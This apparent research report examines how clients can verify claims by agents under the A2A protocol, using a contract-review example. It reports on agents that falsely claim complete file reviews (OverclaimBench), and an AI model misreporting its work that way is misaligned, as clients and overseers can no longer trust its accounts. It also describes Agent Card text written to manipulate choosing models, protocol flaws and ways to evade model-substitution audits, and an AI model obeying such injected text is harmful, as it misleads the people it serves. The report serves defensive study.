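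The required parts of the header don't include a date either, so someone could serve last year's card and its signature would still be valid. An attacker could also remove the signature, because the protocol allows unsigned cards. To benefit from signatures, a client therefore has to refuse unsigned cards, at least from operators it knows sign theirs.

Signatures are most useful when the client gets the card from a registry or a saved copy. The TLS certificate then identifies the registry, not firm F, and according to AG2, somebody who substitutes a card can send the client's calls to another host or remove a login requirement.

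### What firm F's signature proves

If firm F's card contains the sentence "deletes all contracts after review", and the purchasing agent verifies the card's signature with a key that firm F handed over in person, the company can prove that firm F published the sentence, but not that firm F deletes the contracts.

The signature helps more with claim 1, that firm F runs the agent. The signed card gives the address where clients send work, so firm F has vouched for that address, and the TLS certificate ties the connection to it. Together, the signature and the certificate show that firm F designated this server to receive the contract. They don't show who operates the server, but they may be enough to establish who is responsible for it.

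The signature also doesn't cover pages that the card links to. If the promise to delete contracts is in firm F's terms of service, the card may contain only a link to them, and firm F can rewrite the terms without invalidating the signature. After login, an agent can also offer an extended card whose contents differ from one client to another. A careful client would save its own copy of both the card and the terms.

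### Eleven gaps in the specification

Lotfi and colleagues looked for guarantees that the specification itself fails to provide. Their tool, A2ABREAK, uses language models to turn the text into a finite state machine and then searches the machine for flaws. It first broke the specification into 929 statements and checked each against the original text. Only 283 described states or changes of state, and most of the rest covered details such as which fields an object must have. From the 283, the tool built a machine for each of the six stages of an exchange, then joined the machines and merged duplicates, which left 37 states and 76 transitions. The language models then searched for weaknesses, such as a sensitive step with no authorisation check, and tried to refute each candidate they found.

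The analysis assumes that every party, including the attacker, obeys every MUST and SHOULD and turns on every optional safeguard, such as card signing. A flaw counts only if an attacker can defeat one of the specification's stated security goals without breaking any of its rules. Fixing a bug in one company's software wouldn't remove such a flaw, because the flaw is in the rules the software follows.

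Five runs produced 17 candidates. The automated check rejected one, and three of the researchers reviewed the other 16. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules prevented the attack. Of the confirmed flaws, two concern discovery, one initiation, four task execution and four task interruption. For example, the protocol sets no time limit on a paused task, so the purchasing agent could wait indefinitely for a review that never resumes.

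The researchers describe three of the flaws in detail.

The protocol provides no way to include evidence that an agent has the skills its operator lists. Firm F could advertise that its agent reviews German leases, receive a confidential lease and return an invented table without causing a protocol error.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party sign an attestation that links a skill to the agent's identity, its signing key and a validity period. Before sending a sensitive task, the client would have to verify the attestation using the third party's key, which it would take from its own list of trusted keys, never from an address in the card.

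They note that this attestation wouldn't cover the agent's behaviour at run time. It would also be only as good as the third party's tests. But it could greatly reduce the work of testing, because one tester could prepare the test contracts once for all of firm F's clients.

When a job passes along a chain of agents, A2A messages don't carry the identity of the person or company that started it, so each agent can identify only the parties it deals with directly. Suppose the review agent passes some pages to another firm's translation agent, which needs access to the purchasing company's document store. The translation agent pauses its task with the state "auth required", and the review agent passes the request on by pausing its own task.

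The specification normally requires a message explaining what authorisation the agent needs, but nothing in the protocol proves where the request began. The purchasing company sees firm F asking for access and may not realise that another firm will use that access. The service that issues the credential doesn't have this information either. The specification recommends that only the agent that requested a credential be able to use it, but Lotfi and colleagues object that the protocol never identifies that agent.

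The proposed fix is a signed token, sent with the task, that records the original requester and the chain of delegation. Every "auth required" signal would have to include this record. The resulting credential would work only for a named service and only when used by the agent that holds a particular key, so an intermediary agent could not reuse it.

**Contexts without owners.** A context is a conversation that can span several tasks, so that the agent can draw on what came earlier. The purchasing company might use one for months while it negotiates with a supplier. Lotfi and colleagues found no rule that a context belongs to the client that started it. Another client that knew the context's identifier could open a task in it and receive answers that draw on the company's history. That client's messages could also distort the answers the company gets later. The proposed fix is for the server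 to link each context to its authenticated creator and reject everyone else unless the owner has agreed to share it.

This third finding is the most open to dispute. The researchers read the access rules in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* as covering only tasks, but the rules apply to "tasks and other resources" and require an authorisation check on every request. A conversation history is arguably a resource. However, the specification lets each agent define its own access boundaries, so an operator could adopt a lax policy and still comply.

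At least one implementation seems to have had this problem. In *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*, the developer amit-raut reported that version 0.3.25 of an A2A software kit accepted a context identifier without checking who owned it. The proposed fix was still awaiting approval in May 2026.

Lotfi and colleagues also tested their three fixes on formal models. They modeled contexts and skills in Alloy, which searches small models of a system for cases that break a stated rule. They modeled delegation in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a series of steps, and used a checker to explore the states the system can reach. Each model included A2A's existing protections and still produced a violation, which disappeared when the researchers added their fix. This is good evidence that the fixes are logically sound, but the models are simplified, and the researchers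 haven't yet tested these fixes in A2A's official software kits or verified the fixes for the other eight flaws.

### How complete the list is

Lotfi and colleagues report a precision of 73.3% and an F1 score of 84.6%. Precision (P) is the share of reported flaws that are real, here 11 of the 15 that remain after removing the duplicate. Recall (R) is the share of real flaws that the tool reported. F1 combines the two:

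F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

With a precision of 11/15, an F1 of 84.6% requires a recall of 100%, meaning the tool missed nothing. But measuring recall requires a list of the real flaws, and the researchers don't name one that is independent of their tool. The figure makes sense only if the list contains only flaws the tool itself proposed. If A2A had another 11 flaws that none of the five runs detected, recall would be 50% and F1 about 59%.

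The tool has probably missed something. In tests on 14 other protocols whose state machines experts had checked by hand, it recovered 104 of the 108 states but only 210 of the 297 transitions, even with a language model to match names that differed in wording. If its model of A2A has similar omissions, it could not have found flaws that depend on the missing transitions.

The automated check was also weak, catching only one of the five false candidates among the 17. Reviewers who had helped write the paper caught the other four, so an independent review would be valuable. Still, the tool seems to have been better than a language model alone. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the state machine, it proposed nine attacks in two runs, and all nine failed verification. The percentages matter less than the 11 findings, which anyone can compare with the specification's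 text.

### Screening the text of Agent Cards

A client could also check the card's wording for signs of manipulation. When an agent chooses between other agents, its language model reads their descriptions, and a description can contain instructions aimed at that model. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) identifies ten kinds of manipulation. Some influence the choice of agent, for example through exaggerated claims. Others misrepresent the agent's abilities, or hide harmful text with look-alike characters or long irrelevant passages.

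To see what real cards contain, they probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people labelled the cards independently, agreed on 300 and settled the other 10 by discussion. They classified 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency analysis agent, included an instruction that the agent should be "the top recommendation".

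The screening system SECCARD first checks that the agent's card has the eight fields that A2A requires. It then applies fixed rules that add points for warning signs such as invisible characters, suspicious addresses and skills that don't fit the agent's description. Finally, a language model assesses the meaning of the text. This model has no tools or memory, so if the card's text manipulates it, the damage doesn't reach the agent that is choosing a partner.

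The researchers compared nine models as the judge on three sets of cards. The first was the 310 real cards, 28 of which were suspicious or malicious. For the second, they took 60 benign cards and made ten altered versions of each, one for every kind of manipulation. The third was 260 manipulative cards written by a language model.

| Judge | Real cards: caught | Real cards: false alarms | Altered cards: caught | Unaltered originals: false alarms | Invented cards: caught |
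|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% |
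| Phi-4 | 100% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

The best result, 97.0% with 1.7% false alarms (one card out of 60), comes from the altered cards. On the real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 bad ones but also flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its warnings were wrong. Some other judges flagged almost half of the benign cards, which would make them impractical for a client that has to decide without human help.

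Each judge's two false-alarm rates should be similar, because the 60 originals were a random sample of the 282 benign real cards. For Claude Haiku 4.5 they are 45.7% and 15.0%, a gap too large to be chance, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues don't explain it. A client should probably plan for the higher rate. The tests may also overstate how well the system works, because the artificial cards follow the same ten categories that it was designed to detect. The researchers leave testing against attackers who adapt to the screening for future work.

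In the contract review, screening could even favour false claims over true ones. The researchers treat unsupported performance figures as a possible sign of manipulation, so firm F's claim to find 95% of unfavourable clauses might raise a warning even if it were true. The claim "Deletes all contracts after review" would probably pass even if false, because it is plainly worded and fits the agent's purpose. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge that they judge only the card's content, not how the agent behaves once the task starts.

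### The core protocol or an extension

There is a reasonable case for leaving many of these matters to implementers. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* treats agents as ordinary business software that can rely on established web security. It allows access rules based on users, roles, projects or organisations, because different companies need different rules. For example, three buyers at the purchasing company might want to share a context, while a law firm might need to keep two of its departments separate. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks* describes one local solution, in which each coordinating agent generates its own context identifiers for the requests it receives.

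Local solutions work less well between companies. A team writing for the Agentic AI Foundation needed to tell a remote agent which user was asking a question, so it put the user's identity in the context identifier. The team says this works "because we own both ends" and would like the protocol to have a proper place for the information. Microsoft (2026) describes putting the user's identity in the message's metadata instead. Two companies with different conventions would need custom code to work together, which A2A was supposed to make unnecessary.

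Standards outside the core protocol could help. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes a separate identity layer that would use cryptography to show who created an agent and what it may do for a particular task. A draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, proposes that calls between A2A agents carry short-lived signed tokens identifying the original requester. But the draft describes the existing token system as one for call chains within a trusted domain, which firm F and its client may not share.

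A2A also allows extensions, which an agent lists in its card. An agent can mark an extension as required and refuse clients that don't support it, but clients have no equivalent way to require an extension. If a client asks for a version of an extension that the agent doesn't support, the agent should normally ignore that request and proceed without the extension, unless it has marked the extension as required. A client that wants a guarantee therefore has to read the card first and withhold the contract if the extension isn't listed.

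Whether an extension is enough depends on who has to cooperate. Lotfi and colleagues suggest an extension for skill attestation, which involves only the client, the operator and the attester. They want the protocol itself to define how credentials are protected along a chain of agents, because a single agent that ignores the rule could expose the credentials. This seems right, although an operator can violate even a MUST without the client seeing it. Evidence about the running software would have to come from elsewhere, such as the hardware.

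The researchers reported the identity and context flaws, which they consider the most severe, to A2A's maintainers along with the proposed fixes. The protocol's steering committee is working with them on the specification, but the researchers don't report which changes, if any, the committee has accepted.

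## Experiments on detecting which model answers

A signed Agent Card can show that firm F claimed to use model M. To check that claim, the client needs evidence from the agent's outputs or from the machine that runs it. Most experiments on outputs have studied model APIs, which take a prompt and return a model's answer with little other software involved. APIs are easier to test than agents, but a careful provider can still evade most of the tests.

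### Why an operator might substitute a model

The obvious motive for substituting a model is to save money. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, which is a form of compression called quantisation, cuts this to 35 gigabytes, so the provider needs fewer expensive processors. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, list other possible substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tuned variant or another company's model. They also note that a provider might redirect requests because the advertised model is overloaded.

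Substitution can also be accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded the answers of its Claude models. At their peak the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet they went undetected for weeks. If firm F rents M from another company and that company substitutes a cheaper model, firm F's claim is false and firm F, like its client, doesn't know it.

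### Comparing samples of text

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the client can't just check whether the API and a trusted copy of M give the same answer. Even when Cai and colleagues switched the randomness off, in a test of two models and 100 prompts, the answers from API services never exactly matched the ones they generated locally, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

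The question is therefore about distributions. Let P(y | x) be the probability of answer y to prompt x. The hypothesis that the provider is honest is

P_API(y | x) = P_M(y | x) for every prompt x the client cares about

and the client rejects it if the answers it has collected would be very unlikely under it. A good test rarely rejects an honest provider and has high power, meaning that it usually rejects a dishonest one.

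Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built such a test from text alone:

1. Send the same prompts several times each to the API and to the trusted copy, with the same settings.
2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token.
3. Add the average count for pairs within the trusted sample to the average for pairs within the API's sample, then subtract twice the average for pairs that mix the two.
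4. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups, recompute the result, and repeat many times. Reject if the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

Suppose pairs of answers from M agree at 12 of 50 positions, pairs from the API agree at 14, and mixed pairs agree at 9. The result is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. It would be close to zero if both samples came from the same model.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantisation and watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text). When one model was replaced by another, the test detected the change every time for most pairs of models, but its power fell to about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family.

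In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 live endpoints, the addresses at which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. They accepted an endpoint if it matched Meta's published weights at either of two common levels of precision, and 11 of the 31 matched neither. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as a completely different model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. But the researchers say they shared nothing with any provider before publication, and others can rerun the analysis with their public code and data.

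A failed test shows a difference, but the cause may be harmless. In a later audit of a Mistral model, the same test rejected the Hugging Face endpoint in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each answer.

### Comparing token probabilities

Before a model picks each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of a few of these probabilities, which contain much more information than the chosen token. The client can compare them with the values its own copy of M produces. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software-only method, but still not accurate enough, because the values vary somewhat between processors and software versions even when the model is the same.

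A client can use log probabilities only if the provider returns them. In March 2025, four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned none, and no provider returned the full set. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found log probabilities at only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers.

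The Rank-Based Uniformity Test avoids this problem by taking all its probabilities from the client's copy of M. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, describe a procedure that needs only one answer per prompt from the API:

1. Send a prompt once to the API and 100 times to the trusted copy.
2. Use the copy to score all 101 answers. At each position, the copy orders its vocabulary from the most likely token (rank 1) to the least likely. An answer's score is the average natural logarithm of its tokens' ranks. If the ranks are 1, 1, 3 and 1, the score is (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 0.27. A low score means that M would have found the answer predictable.
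3. Compute where the API's answer falls among the copy's answers:

   r = (number with a lower score + U × number with an equal score) ÷ 100

   where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.
4. Repeat for many prompts and check whether the values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API runs M, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution as the other 100, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. A different model tends to choose words that M wouldn't, which pushes many of its answers towards one end. The test measures unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic. For n prompts, with the values of r sorted from lowest to highest, it is

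ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

With five prompts, perfectly even values would be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Two invented audits show the difference:

| Model behind the API | Values of r, sorted | ω² |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.08, 0.35, 0.41, 0.77, 0.92 | 0.03 |
| A substitute | 0.58, 0.74, 0.85, 0.93, 0.99 | 0.62 |

An honest provider would exceed roughly 0.45 in one audit in twenty, so the client would accept the first API and reject the second.

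Zhu and colleagues compared their test with the one by Gao and colleagues, giving each test 100 answers from the API. They varied the share of requests that went to a quantised model from none to all, and averaged each test's power over that range. A test that ignored the answers and rejected 5% of providers at random would score 0.05.

| Substitute | Rank-Based Uniformity Test | Model equality testing |
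|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rank test is better at detecting 4-bit models, but neither test reliably detects 8-bit ones. A substitute this hard to distinguish from M probably does most jobs about as well, so missing one may matter less than it seems, though the client would still be paying for a model it didn't get.

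On live services, the rank test rejected Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita. It rejected the same model running on a different processor in only 9% of trials. It rejected the Mistral endpoint with the missing space in only 19%, because a missing space barely changes how predictable the rest of the answer is.

### How a provider could evade the tests

Cai and colleagues asked how these and other methods would fare against a provider that was trying to avoid detection. They considered four scenarios.

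Text classifiers trained to tell a model's answers from those of its quantised version were right 48.7% to 51.7% of the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had distinguished between different models with about 98% accuracy. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, did little better. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on one general knowledge benchmark, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. When asked what it was, a model gave its family and maker at best. It answered questions about its size or quantisation reliably less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt telling it that it was Llama often made it give the wrong family too.

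**Random mixing.** A provider can send only some requests to the cheaper model. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version, the power of model equality testing fell to about 5%, the rate at which it would reject an honest provider. For smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even without mixing. That is far below the median that Gao and colleagues reported, so a published figure may not apply to the model a client is using.

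The provider can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real M. This defeats any method that relies on fixed prompts, including benchmarks and questions that ask the model what it is.

A provider can stop returning log probabilities. It can also hide the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and blame a poor benchmark score on the temperature.

Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method works reliably against a determined provider, and suggested running the model in protected hardware instead.

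The rank test came out two months later and addresses part of the problem. It uses ordinary prompts, which are harder for a provider to single out, and doesn't need to repeat them. A client could therefore pick prompts from its past traffic, after the provider has already answered them. But Zhu and colleagues haven't tested their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works. Such a provider might send the cheaper model only the prompts on which that model's answers would have ordinary ranks.

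### Resold access to closed models

The rank test needs M's weights, so it works only for models with published weights. For a closed model such as GPT-5, the client can buy answers from the maker to use as the trusted sample. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real Money, Fake Models* to audit "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the makers don't sell it themselves. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the services.

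The researchers examined three services in depth between September and December 2025, testing eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a set of crafted questions and compares the replies with a database of known models to find the closest match. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the advertised one. Another three matched the advertised model but were unusually far from it.

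To check their tools, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints, three serving the claimed model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged an endpoint serving the claimed model in 3% of decisions and missed a substitute in 5%. The corresponding error rates for model equality testing were 4.67% and 18.67%. Errors at these rates are very unlikely to account for 11 mismatches out of 24.

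It is less certain which model a service is running than that it differs from the one advertised. Two services' "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition, which is surprisingly good for a model of that size. LLMmap can identify only models in its database, so it might label an unlisted substitute as the most similar model it has. In four other cases, the match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match is evidence of a model's identity but not proof, and doesn't establish intent to deceive.

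A service can provide the advertised model and still give less accurate answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its advertised identity at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had reduced how much the model could reason before answering. This would harm the purchasing company as much as a different model would, even though claim 2 would still be true.

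Price did not predict quality. Several sellers elsewhere in the market now display badges reading "model verification passed". Like an unsupported skill on an Agent Card, such a badge is weak evidence because the seller controls it. The audit covers three unofficial resellers, so the 45.83% figure isn't an estimate for the other 14 services, let alone for established cloud companies.

### Bills for hidden reasoning

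Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Providers usually hide most of this text but charge for it by the token. According to *CoIn* (2025), the hidden tokens often outnumber those in the answer by ten to one or more. The client can't count the hidden tokens, so it can't verify the bill either.

*CoIn* proposes that a third party check the provider's count of hidden reasoning tokens without revealing the reasoning to the client. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes comparing the bill with an estimate of how much reasoning the question should have needed. But *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a provider could defeat both methods and a third, because each relied on evidence that the provider supplied or could influence. In the worst case, the provider could inflate the count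 by an average of 1,469% without detection, turning a $100 bill into one of about $1,569.

An agent service can also charge for more internal calls than the job required, which *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes as call inflation. If firm F billed the purchasing company for forty model calls, the company couldn't check that the agent had made forty, or that it had needed more than two. A fixed price per contract would avoid the problem, since the company would have no count to check, but it would also give firm F a reason to do less work.

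### When the model sits inside an agent

All of these audits sent prompts directly to a model endpoint. The purchasing agent instead sends a contract to firm F's control loop, which determines the model's input. This invalidates the comparison with M in several ways.

The system prompt is the most serious problem. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues added a hidden prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules. The rank test detected the prompt with an average power of 0.86 or more, although the model itself hadn't changed. An honest review agent also has a system prompt that the client doesn't know. A client that compared the agent's answers with those of M alone would probably reject the agent, and would learn only that firm F had given M some instructions.

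Tools have a similar effect. If the agent looks up a clause in its legal database, the model's answer depends on text the client never sees. The loop may also reformat the answer as a table, and a single missing space caused one of the tests to give a wrong result. The client is unlikely to receive log probabilities, because the artifact contains them only if firm F chooses to include them.

The claim "uses model M" also becomes vague when an agent uses several models. The agent might use a cheap model to split the contract into clauses, M to judge them and a third model to write the comments. The claim would be true, but another model would have written most of the text in the table. A client that cares about the judging should ask for a claim about that step.

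The right reference would be a copy of firm F's whole agent running M. Firm F could build one, or give its prompts, code and tools to someone who could, but it would then lose some of its secrecy. Buying answers from M's maker, as Zhang and colleagues did, provides a reference for the model without the rest of the agent.

Fingerprinting tools such as LLMmap may be more robust. Zhu and colleagues note that fingerprints are meant to stay stable after fine-tuning or a change in deployment. This stability makes them poor at detecting quantisation. A review agent might also refuse these tools' crafted questions, or treat them as a strange contract and return an empty table.

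The client may do better to test for the harm it fears from a substitute. In the shadow API audit, one service's "GPT-4o-mini" matched Qwen2.5-7B, so Zhang and colleagues compared the two models directly. Their scores on graduate-level science questions differed by less than two percentage points, but on the mathematics competition GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4% and Qwen2.5-7B 3.3%. A client that wants to notice a cheaper model should therefore include its hardest contracts in the test, because the cheaper model may handle the easy ones equally well. A poor result would still not show whether the model, the prompt or the database was to blame.

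### Evidence of a change

A client can more easily find out whether an agent has changed than which model it uses. To detect a change, the client compares the agent's current output with its earlier output, which doesn't require a copy of the model. Gao and colleagues pointed out that their test can also detect changes this way, but it's expensive to run often.

Checking a model hourly for a year by log probability tracking would cost about $0.14, compared with $146 for model equality testing. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to an API, asked for one token back and recorded the log probabilities. These fluctuate between identical requests, so they compared averages over several requests. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes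 across 29 endpoints. The method doesn't distinguish a new model from a new processor or an edited system prompt.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues later developed a method that doesn't need log probabilities. At its lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time. On a few prompts, which they call border inputs, two tokens are almost tied and the answer varies. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, so that only one of the two tokens still appears. To find border inputs, they sent random prompts three times each and kept those that got more than one answer. For most of the commercial APIs they tried, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. They tested the method on 131 endpoints serving 78 models, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the text.

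The purchasing company can't set the review agent's randomness or isolate its first token, but it could adapt the idea. Suppose it finds a clause that the agent flags in about half of its reviews. If the agent flagged the clause in 10 of 20 runs in October and in all 20 in November, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 times. The company doesn't need to know the system prompt to make this comparison, as long as the prompt stays the same.

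An update to the legal database could produce such a result even if the model had not changed, or the agent may have remembered the contract from October. A weekly test at the usual 5% significance level would also raise two or three false alarms a year about an agent that never changed, so the company would need a stricter threshold.

A confirmed change gives the company a good reason to ask firm F what happened and to repeat its own trial of the agent's accuracy. Checking for changes can't confirm claim 2, because an agent that has used a cheaper model since its first day would show no change.

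## Experiments on testing an agent's behaviour, tools and memory

The most direct way to test claim 5, the 95% recall figure, is to send the review agent contracts whose unfavourable clauses the client already knows. This tests the agent as a whole, so the client doesn't need to know which model, prompt or database produced the table.

### Planting clauses in contracts

The client could take old contracts that its lawyers have already cleared and insert one unfavourable clause in each. This takes less of a lawyer's time than marking up a whole new contract. The client could also send the unaltered versions as separate tasks to measure the rate of false alarms.

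The client has to make sure that each planted clause is a fair test. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, where they hid defects in collections of files for coding agents to review. For each defect, they recorded every file and line needed to recognise it. They then confirmed that a model given only those files reported the defect, and that it reported nothing once they repaired the defect or withheld any of the files.

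A lawyer could apply the same checks to a liability clause that looks harmless on page 4, but whose cap is removed by a definition on page 31. If an agent flags the clause without having page 31, it is probably reacting to the wording of page 4, so the clause is a poor test of whether the agent can connect the two pages.

Even an established benchmark's answer key can contain errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. A client whose answer key had a similar share of errors would reject good agents.

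The result also needs a confidence interval. If the agent finds a share p̂ of n planted clauses, the 95% Wilson interval for its recall is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Suppose the agent finds 96% of the clauses:

| Clauses planted | Clauses found | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 90.2% to 98.4% |
| 200 | 192 | 92.3% to 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 960 | 94.6% to 97.0% |
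| 2,000 | 1,920 | 95.0% to 96.8% |

With 200 clauses, the result is consistent with firm F's claim, but also with a recall of 93%. The client would need about 2,000 clauses to confirm a claim that is only just true. A short trial is much better at exposing an exaggerated claim. If the agent found only 170 of the 200 clauses, the interval would run from 79.4% to 89.3%, and the client could reject the 95% figure.

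The interval accounts only for random sampling error. Lawyers will tend to plant the kinds of clause they already worry about, and the agent may do worse on kinds they didn't think of.

### What one success rate leaves out

Suppose the client instead counts whole contracts, and the agent gets the entire table right for 90% of them. If the client sends eight contracts, the chance that all eight tables are right is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, noted that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating, because reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify. At 98%, the chance that all eight tables are right is about 85%.

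The 43% figure assumes that the eight results are independent. This is reasonable for eight unrelated contracts, but often wrong for eight runs on the same contract. For example, two agents could both have a 90% success rate, where the first has a 90% chance of success on every contract and the second always succeeds on nine contracts in ten and always fails on the tenth. If the client picks a contract at random and runs it eight times, the first agent has a 43% chance of succeeding every time, and the second has a 90% chance.

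Researchers use two measures to tell such agents apart. As *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines them, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. After c successes in n runs, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs has a pass@3 of 100% and a pass^3 of 47%. A client that sends each contract once and uses whatever comes back should care much more about pass^k.

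Recent experiments found that agents often solve a task on some attempts but not others, and that their successes cluster strongly on particular tasks. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted planning and optimisation problems three times each. On the easy problems, its average success rate was 39.6%. It solved 56.3% of them at least once and 21.9% all three times. If the problems had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved only about 6% all three times.

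*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a Claude Sonnet model run five times on each of 87 tasks. The model passed 19.3% of individual runs. It passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 (13.8% of the 87) all five times.

Clustering means that running a difficult contract again may not help, because the agent may fail on it every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analysis, and in one category, 11 of 13 agents did not get any task right on all three attempts. But clustering makes failures easier to avoid, because a client that knows which contracts cause trouble can keep those for its lawyers. To find them, the client should send many different contracts and repeat some of them.

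Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They measured outcome consistency, which is the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task. The value is 1 if an agent succeeds five times out of five, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. It is also 1 for an agent that always fails, so it measures how repeatable the outcome is and ignores how good it is. Consistency was low for all the models, although the researchers had turned off the random choice of words wherever the model allowed it. Overall reliability, which also includes robustness and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence, improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose much faster.

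Many of the models handled simulated tool failures well but were sensitive to the wording of the request. A trial that always uses the same instruction could therefore mislead a company whose buyers each phrase the request differently.

Small differences between agents, or between two versions of one agent, take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of a 500-task coding benchmark, according to which it takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark to detect an improvement of two percentage points, and about 36 to detect an improvement of one point. Few clients could afford that many runs, so most will notice only large changes in quality.

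### Whether agents describe their work accurately

An agent often returns its result with an account of what it did. If the review agent writes that it read all forty pages, the client might take this as a reason to trust the table.

Smyth and colleagues tested such accounts with OverclaimBench. Twelve models reviewed between 100 and 519 files in each of five scenarios, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs, and had to say how they had scoped the review. Each model could hold all the files at once. The researchers recorded every tool call and counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it had reached the model.

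By this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% explicitly claimed to be complete and another 27.5% didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Some of this difference may come from the scenarios, which varied in both the amount of reading and the difficulty of the defects.

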